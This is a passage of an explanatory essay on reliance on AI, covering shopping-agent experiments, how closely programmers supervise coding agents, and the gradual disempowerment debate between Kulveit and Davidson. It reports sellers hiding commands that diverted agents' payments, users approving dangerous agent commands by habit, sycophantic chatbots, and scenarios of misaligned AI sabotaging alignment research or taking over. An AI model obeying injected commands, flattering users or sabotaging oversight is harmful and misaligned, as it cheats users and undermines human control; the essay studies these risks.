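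No expert knowledge can settle whether a particular man loves a particular woman, so a chatbot that answers from her description of his texts is guessing, however confident it sounds. A friend who has met the man may know more, and the man himself certainly does. In the Claude conversations, other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject of reality distortion potential, so users were often relying on the chatbot where it could help least.

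Personal decisions also involve people who never agreed to the use of AI. When a man lets a chatbot decide how to answer his partner, she may think the words are his and base her own decisions on them, whereas a patient who trusts a bad doctor takes the risk herself.

Deferring to an AI is easiest to justify in an emergency. Sharma and colleagues accept that when someone is in immediate danger, safety should come before helping them reach their own decision. For example, a suicidal person needs to be told clearly where to get help.

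At the other extreme, some Claude users asked about decisions with almost nothing at stake, such as "should I shower or eat first". Following the answer does no harm on any given morning, and it may help someone too exhausted or depressed to start the day. Asking becomes dependence if the person can no longer get going when the chatbot is down.

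## Letting AI agents choose and act

Someone who gets advice or a draft from a chatbot still has to act on it, but an AI agent can act for them. The user states a goal, and the agent searches for options, picks one and buys or books it. The user then sees either the result or a request for approval.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose Maria asks an agent to get her "good headphones for under $100". The agent has to guess what she would like. She wears glasses, and tight headphones give her a headache, but she doesn't think to mention it. If she had shopped herself, a review complaining about a tight fit would probably have reminded her.

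The agent can search only the shops that give it access. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so another company's agent may never see what Amazon sells. Elsewhere it finds forty pairs, compares eight and ignores the rest, including one with wide, soft ear pads. Maria doesn't see the pairs it left out, so she can't object to their exclusion.

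Finally, the agent asks whether to buy a pair for $89. The price is within her limit and its last five purchases were fine, so she taps yes out of habit, without comparing the headphones with any others.

### How agents choose from a page of products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do with a request as vague as Maria's. The researchers built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told the agent that the customer had no particular requirements and asked it for something that would suit "a typical person". For each of eight kinds of product, they created 500 arrangements, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings and labels.

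All three main models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the far-left column and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it.

The researchers compared these influences by estimating how much each one added to a product's score. In their model, the chance that an agent picks a product is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) for all eight products. For Claude, the label "Overall Pick" added 1.06 points, which multiplies the odds of being picked by e^1.06, or about 2.9. This would raise a product's chance from 10% to 24%.

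| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Some of this is sensible, because a shop's recommendation can be informative and the first results in a real shop are often the best matches. But shops also sell the top places, so an advertiser might lose a little from the "Sponsored" label and gain much more from the position.

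The agents also sometimes missed lower prices. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. These mistakes would cost a customer little, because they became rarer as the price difference grew.

Clear instructions help with some of these problems. The latest models in the study almost always followed a stated budget, colour or brand. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but telling them to ignore position made little difference. Maria could therefore have solved her problem by mentioning her glasses, if the listings described the fit, but she could not have stopped the agent from favouring the top row by telling it not to.

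In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the choice of product depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one particular Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models bought it in about 25%. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. An update like this could change which products a customer gets even if her own preferences stay the same. The experiment can't show that agents choose worse than people do, because it did not include human shoppers, who also tend to favour the top of a page.

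Sellers can exploit these habits. The team had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the most successful one raised the share by almost 24 points.

### Taking the first offer

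*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when sellers have agents too. In this simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors by searching a directory, exchanging messages with businesses' agents and paying for one of their offers.

The researchers scored each purchase as the value of a satisfied request minus the price. They set that value at twice the average price of the items. If a dish usually cost $11, buying it for $10 from a suitable restaurant gained the customer $12. If she had asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, she lost the full $10, because a partly satisfied request had no value in the scoring. Most real customers would still enjoy the meal, so these scores overstate the harm from small mistakes.

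When the agents received a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results reduced performance further. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the list.

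The agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the smallest advantage was about 4.5-fold. In that case, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

A business's place in the search results hardly mattered to the leading models. Agents that negotiate favour whoever replies first, while agents that choose from a page may favour options in certain positions on it.

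Taking the first acceptable offer does no harm if the others are no better. But it may help explain why longer lists led to worse results, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. If agents choose this way, a restaurant could gain more from replying faster than from improving its food.

The researchers also had some businesses cheat, for example by claiming fake awards or by hiding commands to the customer's agent in their business descriptions. Almost none of these tricks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the cheating business.

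### Tests from 2026

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured in money how much sellers can influence an AI agent's choices. An agent chose between two closely matched products, one of which had an extra sentence in its description, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." The researchers then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time.

At equal prices, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of the time, but they differed in how large a price increase they could offset. The weakest lost its advantage when the product cost 1.6% more, and the strongest lost it when the product cost 21.4% more. With the strongest wording, a seller could charge about $21 more for a $100 pair of headphones before losing the advantage.

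A claim about sales may tell the buyer something useful, but the agents' strong preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" is harder to defend, because both sentences state the same fact. The project page for Cherep, Ma and colleagues' *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2026) reports that edited product photos also consistently shifted models' choices.

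Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, such as GPT-4o. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* includes GPT-5.4, which chose a three-star hotel over a more expensive four-star one regardless of their order. Some small models chose the four-star hotel. Neither choice is wrong, but someone who says only "book me a hotel" may get a different one depending on which agent she uses. GPT-5.4 already has a successor, which may choose differently.

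### How closely programmers supervise their agents

Programmers have handed the most work to AI agents so far. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step but keep watching and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although people who come back 750 times may have trusted the agent more from the start.

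Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence that people approve requests out of habit. Users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the actions were probably harmless. To test whether people would catch a harmful one, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

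The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it used these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. In October 2026 it announced that this check would become the default in most Claude apps.

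Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of single actions. Some rejections were probably just requests for changes. Still, people seem to think harder about a whole plan than about one of many requests to run a command.

Programmers' use of agents is a poor guide to how everyone else uses them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Claude, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The sample also included small errands such as restaurant reservations. Counting actions overstates programming's share of use, since an agent may edit a file hundreds of times in one project but need only a few actions to book a table.

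A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications itself. Even at that low rate, a long task with 100 actions would include almost one irreversible action on average.

### What shoppers say and what they do

Survey results vary widely on whether people would let AI buy things for them. In a survey for the advertising agency Croud, 69% of more than 2,000 Americans said they would let AI buy something without approving the transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them*. But PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that only 6% would let an agent make a purchase on its own, although more than half would let one search and compare.

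Much of this gap could be because Croud and PYMNTS asked different questions. Someone who would let an agent reorder toilet paper, but nothing else, might answer yes to Croud's question and no to PYMNTS's.

Other surveys are closer to the lower figure. The research firm Gartner surveyed 322 Americans in January 2026, and no more than 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any category, according to IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026). About 30% would let it narrow down the choices. Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (2026) has a headline about people trusting an agent more than their best friend, but in the Accenture consultancy survey it covers, one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval.

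Interest in shopping agents also exceeds the use of AI for shopping. FashionUnited's *More than half of consumers interested in using Agentic AI tools* reports that 64% of UK online shoppers were interested in trying shopping agents, but only 21% used any AI tools for shopping. The research was for the companies Commerce and PayPal, which both stand to gain if that interest leads to sales.

Completed purchases are much harder to count. Amazon says more than 250 million customers used its shopping assistant in 2026, but that figure presumably includes people who only asked it a question. Target reported a 2,000% rise in visits from AI platforms but did not say how many of those visitors bought anything. None of the merchants in the PYMNTS study could fully connect AI visits to purchases.

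### When an agent gives people more control

A person can make fewer choices and still have more control over her life. Someone who hates comparing electricity tariffs could tell an agent what she wants and spend the evening with her children. An agent could also ask 300 restaurants whether they have a step-free entrance, which hardly anyone would do by phone. It might let a blind person use a badly designed shopping website without a relative's help, or let someone shop online alone when her hands shake too much to fill in a form. The experiments above used simulated customers, so they provide no evidence on how well agents serve disabled people.

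AI agents may not save time either. IT-Online reports that in another Gartner survey, 54% of people who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check all the information it gave them, and 62% said information from AI tools had wasted their time. These figures cover AI shopping tools in general, but an agent that leaves all the checking to its user would have the same problem.

To serve Maria well, an agent needs to find out her goals and pursue them. It could ask how she will use the headphones before it starts searching. But *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats the choice of questions as another way to influence a customer. An agent trying to please a seller could ask about battery life, where that seller's product is strong, and never mention comfort.

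The same paper summarises *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. Some books were randomly selected as sponsored, and many more people chose one of these when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they were simply placed in search results. Participants could then swap their book for a dollar, and the results showed no significant sign that those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot valued theirs less. That weakens the case that they were harmed, but a one-dollar swap is a crude test of whether people got the book they wanted.

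Maria also needs to see some alternatives. The agent could show her three pairs, explain how they differ and list the shops it could not search, instead of asking "Buy this for $89?" She might then notice the ear pads. Comparing pairs takes her longer than tapping yes, so this approach makes more sense for headphones than for toothpaste.

Finally, she needs a way to undo the purchase. According to ConsumerAffairs, Amazon's assistant can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has set, and the customer then has 24 hours to cancel. That helps if she regrets the purchase immediately, but if the headphones arrive three days later and hurt, she needs to be able to return them. An agent could ask for approval less often when the shop accepts returns, and ask mainly before booking non-refundable flights or sending messages that can't be unsent.

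## How individual reliance could become a loss of collective control

If an agent keeps buying Maria the wrong headphones, she can stop using it and go back to shopping for herself. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis concerns a future in which going back no longer helps, because the companies, governments and media around her have stopped depending on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument at length, and a conference version, *Position* (2025), followed that summer. The work is theoretical and reports no experiments.

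In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues used "disempowerment" more narrowly, applying it to an individual's beliefs, values and actions. A person can judge everything in their own life clearly and still live in a country whose economy and government no longer respond to people like them.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. Their argument has six claims:

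1. People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
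4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may even struggle to stay alive.

None of these claims requires AI systems to seek power or conspire.

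Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, he thought a sudden takeover was unlikely and expected machine learning to make society better at getting "what we can measure". Training chatbots on thumbs-up clicks is a small example. Christiano also expected training to produce systems that try to expand their own influence and may eventually cause a sudden breakdown. The six claims do not depend on this second prediction.

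### Explicit and implicit alignment

In a remote mining town, the council can fine the mining company for dumping waste, and the miners can go on strike. These are forms of explicit alignment, in which people steer a system on purpose. The company may also pay for a clinic and a school that no law requires, because miners with children would otherwise move away. This is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, thought and cooperation.

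Now suppose machines dig the ore. The company no longer needs the clinic, and a strike would cost it nothing. The council can still impose fines, but the company now pays nearly all of the town's taxes and can threaten to leave. The residents have lost the implicit protection and part of the explicit one, even though nobody has changed a law or wished them harm.

Kulveit and colleagues believe that people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A commenter on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, points out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. That fits the theory, but the protection can be weak, since governments that needed workers and soldiers have still committed genocide.

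### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Most of the economy is people making things for other people, who can buy them largely because they are paid to work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could instead compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the new jobs they would otherwise move to. If so, households would no longer get most of their money from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

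Rising wages would not rule this out. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. One reason wages could rise first is that people become more valuable while they do the few jobs that machines can't. The model illustrates a possible path and doesn't predict when wages would change or by how much.

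The loss of skill can also begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. A student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years may decide not to study Russian, and a translation agency may stop training beginners. There will then be fewer translators to turn to if AI translates less well than expected. This is one way deskilling could affect a whole society, including people who have never used a chatbot.

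### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. For example, a state that wants skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives.

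An automated economy and army would remove much of a state's dependence on its citizens. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil and so needs less from its citizens. Citizens who pay little tax also tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The parallel only partly supports the theory. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. A country's existing institutions may therefore matter as much as where its money comes from, and the strength of those institutions would vary between countries when AI arrived.

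Kulveit and colleagues also worry that if AI systems draft and interpret legislation, the law could become so complicated that citizens need an AI system to tell them what they may do. Politicians might still vote on every bill without understanding what they were passing.

### How culture could stop serving people

The claim that AI will take over what people think and whom they love is mostly about culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. In their account, culture evolves as recipes, jokes, moral rules and political ideas compete for people's attention, and those that people copy survive.

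Some ideas, such as a good way to store grain or settle a dispute, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread because they exploit fear or because believers punish those who leave. Until now, both kinds have needed living people to carry them, which has limited the harm they can do. A sect that persuades its members to stop eating soon dies out, and a community that adopts a ruinous idea tends to lose out to its neighbours.

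AI could remove this limit, because chatbots could keep writing the sect's pamphlets and answering doubters no matter how many members died. Davidson agrees that once the economy no longer needs human labour, a group can promote a deeply anti-human ideology without becoming less productive. He still expects such ideologies to fail, because people don't want to die and will avoid buying what they offer.

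The change could come in stages. A chatbot might first suggest a phrase, and later write the whole article. Another system selects who sees the article, and a third summarises it for a reader who never opens it. With each stage, the spread of an idea depends more on whether AI systems can easily process it and pass it on, and less on whether a person would have bothered to repeat it.

Kulveit and colleagues give one early example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in the first months of 2023 sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and developers then trained later models on data that included those texts. Even models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

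Sydney shows that a pattern can pass from a machine to human culture and back into machines. But people did much of the spreading, because they found the character funny or alarming. Developers now usually adjust their products to keep the character from appearing, so they can interrupt a loop like this once they notice it and want to stop it.

AI could also speed up cultural change by generating and testing many versions of a message. The persuasion research provides some evidence that this works, but the benefit depends on the model. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, picking the most persuasive of many drafts made a small model clearly more persuasive but hardly helped large commercial ones, so more testing may not add much influence.

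The speed of change matters because societies need time to learn. People gradually came to recognise spam and to worry about what social media does to teenagers. Kulveit and colleagues call such lessons cultural "antibodies" and fear that new forms of manipulation will arrive faster than people can develop antibodies to them. Users soon noticed the flattery in GPT-4o, but subtler manipulation may be harder to spot.

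Companionship and advice matter here because people also pass on culture in private conversations. A new father who asks a chatbot how to get a baby to sleep may get better advice than his aunt would have given. But he doesn't hear how his grandmother did it or learn that his aunt would be glad to help, and he will have less to pass on to his own children. Such losses are probably still small because few adults use chatbots for companionship, but far more people ask them for information.

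### Whether AI makes people's words and ideas more alike

If millions of people consult the same few models, they may also start to write and think alike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI already steers what people create by suggesting phrases and influencing their taste. They cite work by Hohenstein and colleagues on how AI affects language in conversation, but give no data on whether people's writing, speech or ideas have become more uniform.

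Uniformity is hard to notice in a single piece of work. Suppose ten people write wedding speeches on their own. All ten speeches are different, and three are good. If they use a chatbot instead, all ten are competent, but seven open with the same joke. Each speech is at least as good as before, and only a guest at several of the weddings would notice the loss of variety. Researchers therefore have to compare texts with one another as well as rate each one, and they need a group that wrote without AI.

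Some experiments showed people's answers moving in the same direction. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people moved towards whatever answer the chatbot suggested, right or wrong. In a shopping test, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit much more often than other models did, so if everyone shopped with it, many would buy that watch. A wider choice of models could preserve some variety, as long as they didn't all tend to make the same choices.

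A chatbot can persuade people without making their opinions more alike. If it moves everyone 10 points towards banning petrol cars, the average changes but people disagree as much as before. Opinions converge only if those who start furthest from the chatbot's position move more than the rest. Sycophancy can push people further apart, because a model that agrees with everyone will confirm opposite views. Two neighbours might come to write in the same style while each grows surer that the other is wrong.

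Even clear evidence that language is becoming more uniform would not show that people have lost control. National schools and television have made people within a country speak more alike, but they still argue about what schools should teach and what to watch. A shared style can also help someone who writes poorly in a second language. Readers who get bored can ask for something different, and developers can train models to give more varied answers.

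Uniformity becomes more dangerous when everyone makes the same mistake, because nobody approaches the problem differently. Uniformity also gives a developer more influence over the culture, since changing one model could change how millions of people write. But a company would hold that power, and people can regulate or replace a company. To show that humans had lost control, researchers would have to find that people wanted a different culture and could no longer produce it.

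### How problems spread between systems

The economy, culture and the state can correct one another. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their profits for decades to influence the law and people's attitudes to smoking.

An attempt to fix one system can also put more strain on another. If the miners lose their jobs, the government might tax the company and pay them an income. The miners would then depend on the government, and the government on the company, but neither would need the miners. A government that can block harmful AI content could also block criticism of itself. Giving voters more control would protect them from the government but give more power to anyone who could manipulate them.

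These connections don't determine the direction of change, however. Davidson asks why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't help one another keep doing so. One of the paper's co-authors replies that the feedback could easily go the other way. Both can be right, so the fifth claim explains how a decline would spread but doesn't show that one will begin, which depends on the third claim.

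### Comfortable and desperate versions

In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less influence on events. In absolute disempowerment, they may no longer be able to meet their basic needs or protect their freedom.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a falling share of economic activity | AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable |
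| Culture | Human art flourishes in a niche, while AI produces and selects most of what people see | Culture becomes incomprehensible to people or works against them |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems largely write and apply the law | The state ignores people's interests, and protest has no effect |

To illustrate the relative version, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the countries around them. The example shows the outcome well, but it is a poor guide to how people might lose control to AI, because those peoples lost their power mainly through conquest and the seizure of their land.

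Most people have almost no influence on the national economy individually, but millions of them can act together, for example by voting out a government that has let the hospitals decline. In the relative version, they might have good hospitals but no way to stop them from declining. Readers who consider only their own tiny share of control may not mind this version, since a comfortable life might seem a fair exchange for it.

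### An invented example of growth

The relative version needs only a small difference in growth. Suppose AI-run and human-run firms start at the same total size, and the AI-run firms then grow by 5% a year and the human-run firms by 3%. After *t* years, the AI-run firms' share of the total is 1.05^*t* / (1.05^*t* + 1.03^*t*).

| Years | Human-run firms (start = 1) | AI-run firms (start = 1) | AI-run share |
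|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 25 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 62% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 72% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 87% |

After fifty years, AI makes the decisions in almost three-quarters of this economy, measured by the size of firms. The human-run firms never shrink in that time and end up more than four times their original size, so the people who manage them may see nothing wrong.

In reality, the gap in growth might close, or customers might pay extra to deal with people. But human managers might hand over decisions when they saw their rivals growing faster, which would speed up the change.

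The example specifies who runs the firms but not who owns them. People could own every AI-run firm, receive all the profits and remove the AI whenever they liked, or one family could own all the firms.

### If people own the machines

Davidson, who describes his post as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper, bases his argument on who owns capital. He agrees that people may stop earning wages. But if AI systems earn none either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition may push an owner to let AI run her business without supervision, but it gives her no reason to give the business away.

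AI systems might be allowed to earn their own money. Davidson expects competition between them to push their pay down to roughly the cost of the computers they run on, which would leave them little to save. Governments could also tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. A commenter objects that companies face competition too, yet some still make profits, reinvest them and build a lasting lead.

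Davidson's answer is more reassuring about humanity's total share than about how most people would fare. If a woman earns $50,000 a year and has $20,000 invested, a 15% return would give her $3,000 in the first year, which would not replace her salary. At 30% a year, her investments would grow to about $276,000 in ten years, but only if she had something else to live on until then. Davidson accepts that his argument points to a strong concentration of wealth.

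Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that ownership is less secure than it looks, because it is hard to know which assets to hold while technology is transforming the economy. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. David Duvenaud, a co-author, made the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin and added that kings once had absolute power and became figureheads.

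Property rights also depend on a government that enforces them. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name, though he has little say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. AI-run institutions might similarly hold money in people's names without giving them real control over it.

Davidson answers that AI systems could invest for people, much as venture capitalists do now, and that this would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned. He also points out that property already depends entirely on the state. In a later reply, someone writing on Kulveit's behalf notes that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right, because although the state enforces property in both cases, its failures do more damage when people have nothing else to live on.

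According to the same reply, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter points out that this restriction would hold back AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concludes that it favours the few who are allowed to invest.

The historical examples also fit Davidson's view better than the paper suggests. The aristocrats lost power to other people, not to an economy without people in charge. One commenter argues that kings didn't lose power smoothly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed. These cases show that owners can lose control of a changing economy, but not that everyone can lose control at once.

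### Institutions that no one really commands

Davidson finds it hard to see how the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people lead the main countries and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, the systems would warn them of what was coming, and a group that small could agree to stop it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

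Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work, because the people at the top often serve the institution's interests more than their own. For example, a chief executive who refuses to automate may lose her job to someone who will, even if she, the board and most of the shareholders would prefer to live in a less automated country.

He expects governments to align their AI systems with the institution. Those systems would then run the state, and its leaders would formally approve the decisions. Aligning them with a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both citizens and officials would resist.

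Davidson asks why leaders would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. He adds that if the AI served the state's official purposes, those would include protecting its people. These are good objections, and the paper gives no detailed account of how a particular president or company head would lose control.

A co-author suggests that leaders might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI acts without human control. Once some leaders had accepted, others would have to follow or fall behind. Davidson says this still involves misaligned AI, because otherwise leaders could hand over control to systems that represented them. The co-author disagrees and says people may knowingly give up long-term interests for short-term gains, whatever kind of AI they can build.

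It may make little difference to a nurse without wealth or political office whether a few people hold all the power or nobody does, but the difference matters more for whether the situation can be changed. A small group of rulers could still change course, and others could bargain with them or overthrow them, whereas if nobody were in control, there would be no one to persuade.

### Whether whoever has the money controls the culture

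Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but argues that if people still have the money, producers will have to make what people want. Davidson also expects those who fall for harmful content to visibly do badly and lose status, and others to copy the people who are flourishing.

Kulveit replies that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. A child doesn't choose their first language, and someone raised among gamblers may want to gamble. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore influences what people will later pay for. He also argues that influence doesn't require wealth. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with little money affect American political debate on Twitter and, he says, even what Elon Musk thinks.

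Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that ideas that make their followers less effective will lose influence. The reply on Kulveit's behalf is that people already produce clickbait for money. The owners of a clickbait company may dislike its effect on the public and still want the company to beat its competitors.

Research on chatbots partly supports both sides. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants preferred flattering replies even though these made them less willing to repair a quarrel, which counts against the idea that demand will weed out harmful content. But in Kirk's four-week trial, people tired of the warmest chatbots, which suggests that tastes can correct themselves. Davidson's filter is also slow, because people can copy those who are flourishing only after the effects become visible, and by then a new product may have replaced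 the old one.

One commenter draws a comparison with the French court before the Revolution, where aristocrats read Voltaire although he attacked their privileges, because no one on their side was as witty. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if only 1% of AI-made content argued for keeping people in charge, it might be as entertaining as the other 99%, and people might prefer it. This is speculative, but researchers could test whether a large advantage in volume still matters when both sides can produce excellent material.

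### How much depends on misaligned AI

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in power. Kulveit disagrees, partly because the two use "aligned" differently. Kulveit calls an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Such a system could help a company sell addictive entertainment. He agrees that aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment if "aligned" means serving the considered wishes of all humanity.

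Davidson says that even using Kulveit's definition, he would worry much more about power-seeking AI. He also doubts that moderately misaligned AI would last, because companies could set millions of AIs to research the problem. He argues that these AIs would be either aligned enough to solve it or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and that sabotage would amount to an ordinary AI takeover.

Davidson then tries to build the best case for the other side. Suppose developers know how to make truthful AI, but find that customers prefer AI that praises their choices and their political party. Companies sell what customers like, and governments buy systems that justify their policies. Truthful versions become rare, and the warnings Davidson was counting on never reach the people who need them. He found this case more convincing than he expected, though he still doubts the threat is large, partly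 because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it.

The first steps of this scenario have more evidence behind them than most of the argument does. Users do reward flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed. But OpenAI withdrew that update, and it has a commercial interest in software that gives correct answers. The evidence shows that companies are tempted to make AI flattering and that one company failed to notice the problem before release, but not that truthful AI is disappearing from the market.

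Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people in power can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might govern better. He thinks refusing to hand over control in that case could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider it a loss if people could no longer direct their own future, however well they lived. Better evidence about AI won't settle this part of the dispute, because people can weigh good government against self-government differently.

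### Which steps have evidence today

The argument joins observations about the present to forecasts about a much more automated world.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Economies depend on human work and spending | Well documented, at least for the United States |
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Historical support, with exceptions |
| People hand thinking and choices to AI | Measured in surveys, logs and experiments |
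| AI can pursue rewards that harm people | Shown on a small scale by sycophancy |
| AI will replace most human work and thought | Forecast |
| Institutions will then stop serving people | Forecast, with rentier states as a partial parallel |
| People will be unable to reverse this | Forecast |

The studies of chatbots mostly support the third and fourth rows, and more such studies would not establish the last three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point by dividing the route into four steps: AI takes over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, they lose every realistic way of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. People who have delegated a great deal to AI may still have the right to decide, other systems or people to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

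Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These would show how far AI had replaced people, but they would be weaker signs that people had lost control. For example, a newspaper could publish only AI-written articles and still hire reporters again if its readers objected.

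A more direct test would be to study institutions that try to stop relying on AI. Researchers could follow town councils that stop using it to assess benefit claims, and record whether the councils can find qualified staff, how much the change costs and how long it takes. If going back became harder every year, that would support the claim that reliance is difficult to reverse, which currently has the least evidence of any part of the argument.

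So far, the probabilities people give for these outcomes are personal judgments. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI in a way that ends in extinction. Davidson thinks it far less likely that everyone would lose power without misaligned AI. The two estimates cover different things, since Critch's doesn't exclude misalignment. Neither estimate is based on a measured trend in human influence.

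## What speeds up reliance and what holds it back

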